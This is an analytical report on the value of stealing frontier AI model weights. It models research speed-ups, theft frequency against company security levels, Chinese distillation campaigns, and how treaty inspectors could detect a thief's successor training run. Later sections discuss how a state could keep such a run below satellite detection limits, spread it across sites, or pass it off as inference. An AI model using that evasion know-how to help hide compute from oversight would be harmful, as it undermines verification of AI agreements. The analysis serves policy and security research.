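In the example, a fourfold increase in coding speed makes research run 1.6 times faster. This gives m = 1.3, and a thief six months behind would keep 1.4 months. Agent-2 speeds up research threefold, which gives m = 2, and the thief would keep three months.

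A country that can't buy many chips may gain somewhat more from the same *a*, because its computing power grows more slowly and so algorithms account for a larger share of its progress. But it also has fewer chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

### Whether research can speed up without more chips

Most disagreement about how large m could become concerns experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it on chips, and the test may take days. If chips are scarce, adding thousands of AI researchers may only lengthen the queue for them.

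Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, takes this view. He said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that automating the research effort is useful but won't drive an enormous gain in capabilities by itself. He also finds it persuasive that AI systems need data about the real world that reasoning can't supply. In the same article, which came out soon after GPT-5, he described AI models as very far from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own. That remark is now out of date, but his point about chips doesn't depend on it.

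Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought told Transformer that limited compute was the strongest objection to a rapid software-driven explosion, but he worries that a capable enough AI could find ways around it, for instance by streamlining experiments. He is less worried about the need for data, because AI companies produce the relevant examples whenever their staff do research.

Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gives the fullest reply to Erdil's kind of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that better researchers choose better experiments, so they learn more from the same chips, and that even the same researchers would achieve more if they thought faster. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no more computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". Alexander argues that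 such small boosts compound, because each improved model gives the next one a slightly larger boost. He accepts that the sceptics are right about the direction of the effect and disputes only its size.

"Somewhat faster" is thin support for large multipliers, and nearly everything in the argument depends on the compounding. Lermen expresses the idea in its simplest form:

dC/dt = kC

C is the AI's ability to do AI research, and k sets how quickly that ability turns into further improvement. The solution, C(t) = C₀e^(kt), grows exponentially. Lermen notes that the equation leaves out slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware and diminishing returns to ideas, which are the factors in dispute.

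Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that those frictions will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Models would become central to building their successors, but adding agents and computing would also add repetition and waste.

The numerical estimates are as far apart as the arguments:

- Transformer cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that progress could become two to 20 times faster. Davidson's own work allows for a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.
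- In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, make algorithmic progress only four times faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors translate this into about twice the overall pace. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, reaches 50 times for algorithms, and chips for experiments are what hold it back.
- A note on the Alignment Forum, as the blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* summarises it, calculates 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no additional chips. Its author assumed feedback too weak to sustain a runaway loop.

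The last estimate is the most useful for judging theft because it shows that m could be large without an intelligence explosion. At m = 3.5, a thief six months behind would keep 4.3 months. But the estimate applies to a model that has completely replaced human researchers, and its parameters were chosen rather than measured, since nobody has such a model to test.

How much a thief with few chips would gain also depends on who is right about experiments. If clever researchers can make up for missing chips, China would benefit more than anyone from a stolen automated researcher, and export controls on chips would protect America less. If they can't, those controls would limit what China gains from the theft.

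*AI 2027* takes a middle position, in which DeepCent works at half of OpenBrain's pace with about half of its computing power, on a mix of chips that are hard to use together. Copies of Agent-2 fix much of the software trouble within a month or so. But the assumption about chips is generous to the thief, because American companies in the story have about seven times China's computing power between them, while 80,000 Hours puts the real ratio at about 16. China could narrow the gap with any single American company by pooling its chips, as it does in the story, but it would start from a weaker position.

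### How many copies a thief could run

A stolen researcher is useful only if the thief can run many copies of it. Lermen assumes agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, which is very fast, and considers 10,000 of them working in parallel. Together they write 10 million tokens a second. At about two FLOP per weight for each token, and with chips that sustain 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second as in the earlier examples, the number of chips depends on how many weights the model uses per token:

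| Weights used per token | Chips for 10,000 agents at 1,000 tokens a second | Chips for 10,000 agents at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 billion | 4,000 | 200 |
| 32 billion (as in Kimi K2.5) | 1,280 | 64 |

These figures are minimums. Agents also have to read long files, and Epoch AI's estimates of how slowly chips run in reinforcement learning suggest the true numbers could be two or three times higher.

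The Chinese state could supply even 120,000 chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated that China would have the equivalent of three million Nvidia H100 chips by mid-2026, and 120,000 is 4% of that. Most Chinese chips are in use for other work, but a government that had made the effort to steal a frontier model could reassign that many.

The experiments need more chips than the agents do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on the experiments they design. A thief that kept the same proportions would need about 170,000 chips for experiments, in addition to 40,000 for the agents. If it had only the 40,000, the agents would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

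A criminal group could perhaps rent enough chips to run a few hundred slow agents, but it would have no AI programme for them to speed up and no chips to train what the agents designed. The thieves that could use a stolen model to speed up their research are states and large companies.

The thief's staff would also have to check the agents' work. Lermen calculates that 10,000 such agents would write about 10^12 tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 10^8 words, so the staff could check roughly one part in 10,000. They could have other copies of the stolen model summarise and review the rest, but they would be trusting a system that someone else trained, without the owner's records of where it tends to fail.

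### The speed-up in late 2026

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research now comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models, but says of fully autonomous self-improvement, "We are not there yet". On CORE-Bench, a public test of research skills in which a model reproduces a published paper's results from its code and data, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. But Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers internal evidence instead.

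In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. According to a summary by gentic.news, the median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The same summary describes a test of judgement in which models were given a research session and asked to choose the next step. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

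These figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The poll also records what staff believe about their output, and the earlier conversions would reduce their estimate of four to an m of about 1.3. The result on choosing next steps may matter more for the future, since Alexander expects better choices to stretch a fixed supply of chips.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index doesn't measure research speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, and m would be about 1.2. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because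 the work it does lead takes time and chips.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Such a system saves researchers a lot of work but is still some way short of Aschenbrenner's automated researcher.

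Outside evidence is scarcer and less dramatic. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over the same period, Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. If AI help had doubled the pace of progress in 2026, the score should have started rising by nearly 30 points a year, and it hasn't.

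That doesn't prove AI help is worthless. Research may be getting harder, so that a growing speed-up only keeps progress on its earlier trend. The largest changes are also recent, and research results take months to reach a model. For late 2026, the figures above fit an m between 1.1 and 1.5, with the upper end resting mostly on companies' own accounts. A thief six months behind would then keep between half a month and two months, and less if the benefit faded as the thief's own models improved.

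The range could soon be out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as Lermen reports, and OpenAI's chief scientist has predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. Both work for companies that benefit from such expectations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks chip or energy shortages are unlikely to stall progress, since no flattening is visible yet. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

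### The successor still needs training

The thief needs computing power to turn new methods into a new model, however fast its research goes. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent eventually has to train its own models. But the stolen model can help the thief find more efficient algorithms, which would make the training run smaller.

Suppose a model as good as the stolen one takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train with today's methods, and ordinary research halves that requirement every eight months, the rate that Lermen cites. After six months of research, the thief would need:

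- 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the ordinary pace
- 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the stolen model made algorithmic research 1.5 times faster
- 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP if it made that research three times faster, as Agent-2 does

With a speed-up of 1.5, which is closer to what the 2026 evidence supports, the thief saves about a quarter of the compute. With Agent-2 it saves almost two thirds, and the run falls well below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but is still nearly twice the European threshold. The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. These runs would only match a model that is six months old by then, so the thief would need a larger run to catch up with the frontier.

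## Whether weights can be stolen again

Even with better algorithms, the thief needs a large training run to catch up with the frontier, unless it steals the next model too. The third premise, that the thief must train a successor to stay current, assumes that it can't steal new models often enough to avoid training. If it can steal every new model, the owner does all the training, and inspectors who watch the thief's data centres find no training runs.

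### What repeated theft is worth

The theft interval, T, is the number of months between one successful theft and the next. Suppose the thief copies the best model in the world on its release day but can't improve it or use it to speed up research. The thief's own programme continues, L months behind the frontier.

As in the earlier worked example, the gap after a theft starts at zero and grows by one month each month, for at most L months.

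- If T is at most L, the gap rises steadily from zero to T, so it averages T/2.
- If T is longer than L, the gap averages L/2 for the first L months and stays at L for the other T − L months.

In the second case the average works out as

average gap = [L × L/2 + L(T − L)]/T = L − L²/(2T)

With L = 6, a thief that steals every four months is two months behind on average, and one that steals once a year is 6 − 36/24 = 4.5 months behind.

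Real thefts wouldn't be evenly spaced. If they happen at random, at a constant average rate, the average gap is T(1 − e^(−L/T)). This is always larger than the average gap for evenly spaced thefts, because the thief spends most of its time in the long waits between successes.

A thief could also stop training and rely entirely on stolen models. Its own models would then never catch up with the stolen one, so the average gap would be T/2 for any T.

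| Months between thefts (T) | Average gap, regular thefts (L = 6) | Average gap, random thefts (L = 6) | Average gap, regular thefts and no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 12 |

A thief that keeps its own AI programme gains little from a theft every year or two, and monitors can still see its training runs. The case in the last column is more worrying. A state that stole one model a year and trained nothing would be six months behind on average, about as far behind as China is now with all its training runs. Few governments would choose this, since the gap would swing between zero and a year, and the state would have no experienced developers if the thefts stopped. But a country with no AI programme to lose might find it attractive.

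### How often a state could succeed

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, is the most detailed public attempt to forecast the security of AI companies. It adapts five security levels from RAND, each matched to a stronger attacker. Level 3 should stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled insider with up to $1 million. Level 4 should stop routine operations by state agencies, with about 100 people and $10 million, and level 5 should stop a leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of defeating that attacker's attempt to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months.

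This definition allows a rough estimate of T. Suppose each attempt lasts two months, the thief tries again as soon as one fails, and its chance of success stays at p. It then succeeds every 2/p months on average. If the company barely meets the standard, p is 5% and T is 40 months, so a thief with L = 6 is about five and a half months behind on average, hardly better off than without stealing. If p is 50%, T is four months. Knowing that a company falls short of a level therefore doesn't tell us how often its weights would be stolen, because p could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

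Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, and that Google might be at level 3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with the weights, which made insiders hard to guard against. He expected American companies to reach level 3 in 2026, and he estimated that getting from there to level 5 would take about 12 months, even if the government treated it as a top priority. Security professionals whom Dean polled anonymously at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030 and that companies couldn't reach level 5 without government help.

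A year may be optimistic. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research cited RAND's view that the necessary research might take as long as five years. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed that the effort would cost about a third of a company's budget, and doubted that any company would pay that while its competitors didn't. Dean's shorter estimate depends on a government stepping in after a theft and on AI systems doing much of the research. But even in a year, a thief with T = 4 could take three models.

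### One theft or several

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 but not its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. One of the scenario's authors later told readers that this had been a toss-up and that another theft was very plausible. He said the scenario stopped at one because the company and the American security agencies could quickly and cheaply make a second theft harder and slower, and because China, by then only two or three months behind, had less to gain from it.

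The first reason is that, in the story, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Agent-3's weights fill about ten terabytes, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. China could still mount a much larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would know of the preparations.

The slower copying matters because the model ages while the thief waits. If copying takes c months and starts on release day, the model is c months old when the thief can first use it. The average gap is then L − (L − c)²/(2T), if T is at least L − c. For L = 6, T = 12 and c = 3, the average gap is 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 months with instant copying, so a three-month delay removes three quarters of the benefit of stealing once a year. A thief that gets access to the model before release avoids much of this loss.

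The second reason is weaker, because a copy that took three months to arrive would still be useful. In the story, DeepCent, the Chinese company, is two or three months behind OpenBrain but works at half its pace, so it needs four to six months to reach OpenBrain's current level. If DeepCent worked at the same pace as OpenBrain, the copy would be nearly worthless by the time it arrived.

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication disagreed with the outcome. He guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of the later models' reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights. He had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because a thief might settle for a compressed copy. He also noted that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes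 good, so a second theft would mean it had lost two of the three.

The evidence since then favors the reviewer's argument about size. Cursor got most of the way to the frontier in programming by adding training to a fixed base model, and a thief who already had the base would want only what the owner had added to it. But a thief who wants a new and larger base model still has to move a very large file.

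In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee considers the possibility that attackers get only one chance to steal the weights, but he wouldn't be surprised if they got many, because security is hard. The number of chances depends heavily on whether the owner discovers the first theft.

### Finding out

Dean expects the American government to learn of the theft of Agent-2 within a month. Much of his forecast depends on that guess, because the discovery prompts the company to tighten its security and the government to help.

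Other espionage has taken longer to discover. Ladish believes that most attacks by states are never detected, because most of the targets named in leaked records of the US National Security Agency (NSA) never appeared in public reports of break-ins. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about 14 months. OpenAI beat its own record on Epoch's index about every 65 days between 2024 and 2026, so a thief with access to its weights for that long could have copied about six record-setting models. T would then be about two months, and the thief would be on average one month behind OpenAI.

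That is close to the worst case, because moving terabytes is easier to notice than reading email. Ladish also explains why a state might not return often to steal more weights, even if nobody had caught it. States spend millions of dollars finding software flaws that the makers don't know about, and each time a state uses one, defenders may notice and fix it, so states choose their targets with some care. Stealing a frontier model would surely be worth using a few such flaws, but stealing every minor release might not be.

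A state can also steal algorithmic secrets repeatedly, and at less risk, because they involve so little data. Dean estimates that a useful month's theft would come to about a kilobyte. The state would still have to train its own models, so these thefts don't undermine the third premise.

### Defending a very large file

The opposite view is that weights are among the easier secrets to protect. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued this soon after GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. He first concedes that attackers need to succeed only once, that strict security slows research, and that a company that adopts it alone may lose staff and customers to rivals.

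His argument rests on two facts about weights. They are large, so a company can limit how fast data leaves a building without interrupting ordinary use. And almost nobody needs the file itself, since customers only send questions and get answers, and researchers can test a model or even train it further through an interface without receiving the weights. He compares weights to the cryptographic keys behind secure websites, which billions of people rely on every day and a handful of organisations keep secure. He thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets in the same way would be too costly.

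Dean's numbers show how much the second fact could matter. He assumes that about 0.5% of employees with access to a company's secrets are leaking them to a rival state, roughly the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. If the same rate held for people with access to the weights, and each person's loyalty were independent of the others', the risks would be:

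| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |

Brundage wants several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, so the last column is the relevant one. Going from 1,000 people who can each act alone to 20 who must act in pairs cuts the risk from near certainty to less than one in 200. The real risk would be higher, because a state that knew the 20 names would concentrate on them, and because hackers can sometimes steal weights without an insider's help.

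Brundage calls confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, a priority for investment, but says that existing versions couldn't handle models as large as those companies sell. Companies also keep copies of a commercial model in many data centres, all connected to customers. An unreleased research model is easier to isolate because it has no customers, though moving the research onto isolated machines might delay it by months. Banerjee thinks these unreleased models are the most worth stealing, so protecting a few of them well would remove much of the value of repeated theft.

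Brundage wants stealing the weights to cost more than training an equivalent model. That is hard to achieve against a state. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon. As training gets more expensive, a billion-dollar theft looks like a better bargain, especially to a government that can't buy enough chips at any price.

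### What the companies have promised

The companies hadn't reached Brundage's goal when he wrote. He said they were improving security gradually, doing as much as they thought they could afford, and that this wouldn't stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems expected soon. Some companies acknowledged this and said they were working towards that goal. Others weren't aiming to keep such attackers out.

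The public commitments have sometimes become weaker. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger security (ASL-3) once the company can't rule out that a model has certain dangerous capabilities. It reached that point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Anthropic narrowed the requirement shortly before the release so that it no longer covered insiders with certain kinds of access. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the timing suggested that Anthropic hadn't been meeting the older version. He had no proof, and he added that other companies' commitments were worse. Still, Dean thought insiders were the hardest people to defend against, and a state that recruits one doesn't need to defeat the rest of the company's security.

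The news since then is mixed. OpenAI has moved engineers to security work, while outsiders have read Anthropic's internal messages. Neither fact is enough to estimate p, because moving staff doesn't test a company's defences and reading messages doesn't show that weights could be taken. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that a determined state would have a much better than 5% chance of stealing weights from at least one leading company. The thief needs only one of them, because the best models from different companies are usually within a few months of each other. T is therefore shorter than if the thief had to steal from a particular company each time.

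### Distillation as a slower transfer that repeats

Chinese developers already copy from American models repeatedly through distillation, without breaking in. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that developers now commonly use distillation to create synthetic training data, which differs from the method Google researchers introduced in 2015 for image and speech models.

The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 is the government's fullest account of Chinese distillation. According to MeriTalk, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy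 for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That description is probably too strong for companies that also train large models, though it fits the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap.

Anthropic has published the most figures. In its earlier complaint, it counted more than 16 million queries from over 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. DeepSeek sent about 150,000 of those queries and Moonshot sent 3.4 million. Moonshot's queries focused on reasoning in long tasks, coding, computer use and vision, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

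PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* reports that Anthropic then accused operators linked to Alibaba of sending more than 28.8 million queries between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic said this was the largest campaign it knew of. The query count is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how much the accused firms' models improved.

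If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the 28.8 million queries would have produced about 29 billion tokens. A thief with the weights could write the trillion tokens of lessons in the previous illustration, some 35 times as many. Training a student model on the 29 billion would take very little computing. For a student that uses 100 billion weights per token, it comes to

6 × 10^11 × 2.88 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

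Four hundred chips could do that in a day, using less than a five-hundredth of the compute that the European threshold specifies. Training-run monitoring would not detect a run that small, though it might detect the earlier, larger run that produced the student model.

Companies can start distilling each new model soon after its release. Futures Forum (2026), an anonymous blog summarising Anthropic's account, reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is a single case, but the method doesn't prevent other companies from doing the same, so T for distillation may be as short as the time between releases.

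Distillation is much less valuable than having the weights. The distiller has no access to unreleased models, learns only from the questions it asked, and can learn only as much from the answers as its own model allows. The public service also refuses some dangerous requests, so its answers should contain less help with weapons than an unguarded copy would give.

A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, likewise describes distilled models as cheaper products that don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The memo also warns that distillers can leave out the original's safeguards, and in that respect a distilled model is as uncontrolled as a stolen one.

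China's lag of about six months already reflects distillation, so adding distillation to the theft calculation as another way to catch up would count it twice. It needs a separate adjustment only if somebody stops it. The US government promised in spring 2026 to counter distillation, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

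If the plan worked and L rose to the 13 months that China's computing power alone would suggest, a theft every year would cut the average gap to six months. China would gain seven months from the thefts, compared with 1.5 months when L is six. It would be back where it is today, and its main source of American capabilities would be stolen weights, which it could use without leaving a record of queries for the owner to count.

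## Whether the next training run would be seen

A thief that can't steal each new model as it appears will eventually need a training run of its own. The fourth premise of the ageing argument is that monitors would notice that run. The relevant thief is a state, because a criminal group couldn't train a successor. A state can also keep inspectors out and punish people who talk.

To detect a training run, an observer has to find a site with enough chips and then work out what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a model, run one for customers or simulate the weather. Most of what a foreign government can learn from outside is about the site and gives only hints about how the chips are being used.

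### Chips, buildings and people

AI chips come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors posted at those companies could follow each new chip to the data centre where its buyer installs it. Existing chips are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only 15% of them in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

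A count of a state's chips sets an upper limit on the training runs it can carry out but doesn't show which runs it has chosen, and for China even that limit is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and more than 30 times the 21,000 chips in the illustrative run at the start of this report. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these chips, so more than half of the median estimate is undocumented.

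Public records expose some of the illicit chip trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities paid about $30,000 a chip in the purchases it traced, and at that price the shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military has published. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government has also secretly tracked shipments of AI hardware to see whether they ended up in China.

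Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The estimate relies on one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than one open study. But these figures apply to sites whose owners aren't hiding them. If a state is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

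Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also draw loads that size, and the utility belongs to the country under suspicion. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed, though it isn't clear that anyone could build one big enough to train a frontier model.

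*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a list of more than 500 AI supercomputers from public data and estimated that they made up only 10% to 20% of the total. Satellite images can still provide an independent check on permits and company publications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Only people can directly reveal what a training run is for. An engineer knows whether a cluster is training a model and may know whether the work began with stolen weights. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews, both long used in other fields, are likely to be effective. But both depend on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are, and a state would presumably choose a small, loyal team for a project that used stolen weights.

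### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

If a treaty let inspectors into declared data centres, they could add up the chips' recorded work, as described earlier. That only helps if the records are true, and Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to test them:

- Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match.
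- They could try to recognise training from measurements such as power use. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the state is trying to fool them, unless inspectors get temporary access to the code.
- They could limit the data that flows in and out of each group of chips, for example 128 at a time. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while text answers take very little data. The limit would allow inference and make a large joint run inefficient.
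- They could attach a secure processor to each chip to record or restrict its work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

They concluded in November 2024 that it "appears difficult" to verify that known chips aren't carrying out a large run, because a trusted data centre would be hard to achieve and a determined state could adapt to many of the other checks. They didn't think it was hopeless, since physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They also thought many agreements could be verified even at short notice if governments wanted them enough and the monitored countries took part. But they warned that the vast majority of the methods they studied would first need years of research and development.

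Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors must account for all the work done at known data centres, and they must establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | What it could reveal about undeclared training | Main difficulty |
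|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Logs of work that the owner didn't declare | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors beside the chips, such as power meters | Declared work that doesn't add up to the chips' total activity | Someone must build the sensors and trusted computers to analyse the results |
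| Whistleblower programmes | Violations at known or hidden sites | The number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of either | Whether accomplices can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Evidence about either, without the other state's consent | Third parties can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. For hidden sites, that is much easier to imagine for the three layers that depend on people than for the technical ones. Inspectors can't install a power meter in a building that nobody knows about, so the technical layers would help there only if every chip came from the factory with its monitoring device. The layers that depend on people also need the least preparation, while states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances.

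The study covers only runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Training a successor to a stolen model would usually fall within that scope, but the smallest runs that a thief might find useful would not.

### Why track chips and not search for hidden data centres

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into following chips from the factory. They would still watch data centres, but they give four reasons to expect less from looking for secret ones:

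- Advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one.
- Covert data centres may be hard to detect.
- Chips are closer to what a treaty wants to control, which is AI work and not buildings.
- The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten reached a compatible result when they asked which part of a treaty would fail first as dangerous models needed less computing. They concluded that the search for hidden computing capacity would fail first, because smaller sites leave fewer traces and there are more buildings to check. Watching declared sites and tracking new chips would keep working fairly well, because inspectors deal with chips one at a time.

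Tracking has one large gap: chips that have already left the factory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips, leaving 4.5 million. It attributes about 1.1 million of these to China, and the rest are split between smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, but that around a million chips might stay unaccounted for. A state that began hoarding before a treaty took effect would draw on that stock, and better controls on new chips wouldn't recover it.

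### What the stolen model changes

A thief may need a smaller training run to build a successor than a developer starting from scratch would, for the reasons given in earlier sections. The table converts those examples into chip counts, assuming that each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days and draws about a kilowatt, so 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 MW.

| What the thief trains | FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Power |
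|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the scale of a large frontier run | 5 × 10^26 | 116,000 | 116 MW |
| An equal to the 9 × 10^25 model with today's methods | 9 × 10^25 | 21,000 | 21 MW |
| The same after six months of ordinary research | 5.4 × 10^25 | 12,500 | 12.5 MW |
| The same with algorithmic research 1.5 times faster | 4.1 × 10^25 | 9,500 | 9.5 MW |
| The same with algorithmic research three times faster | 1.9 × 10^25 | 4,400 | 4.4 MW |
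| A small student taught by the stolen model | 2.6 × 10^24 | 600 | 0.6 MW |

Real chips often run more slowly than this, which would raise the numbers by half or more.

With the research speed-up that the 2026 evidence supports, the stolen model's help shrinks the run from 12,500 chips to 9,500, and both sizes are near the limit of satellite detection. Only the larger speed-up, which nobody has yet shown, takes the run well below that limit. The small student model is much harder to detect, but it usually won't be better than the model that taught it.

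Satellites show sites of 10 to 20 MW, but not whether a successor model is being trained there. A state with dozens of large data centres could train it in a known one and conceal the purpose. Without inspectors inside, an observer would have little evidence of the training.

A run can also spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that a few groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which no government could organise in secret. This is good evidence against a run on scattered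 household devices, but weaker evidence against a run by a state that owns the data centres and the cables between them.

Reinforcement learning makes the purpose of the computing harder to recognise, because much of it is inference that chips in separate places can do. A limit on data flow between groups of chips would hinder the step that updates the weights but not most of the model's attempts at tasks. Generating training examples for a student model is also inference, and it took more than three quarters of the computing in the earlier distillation example. A thief could claim that either kind of inference was serving customers.

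*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper about agreements between rival states, predicts that inspectors will need to check more than a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference.

Stricter limits could close the legal gap that opens when a thief adds a little training to a finished model. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements, and four of the proposals name a figure. The strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and one proposal also prohibits post-training above 10^23. The thief in the earlier example, who added 5 × 10^25 FLOP to a stolen model, would have used 500 times that post-training limit. But at the speed assumed in the table, 23 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. No satellite could find a site that small, so enforcement would depend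 almost entirely on chip tracking and informers.

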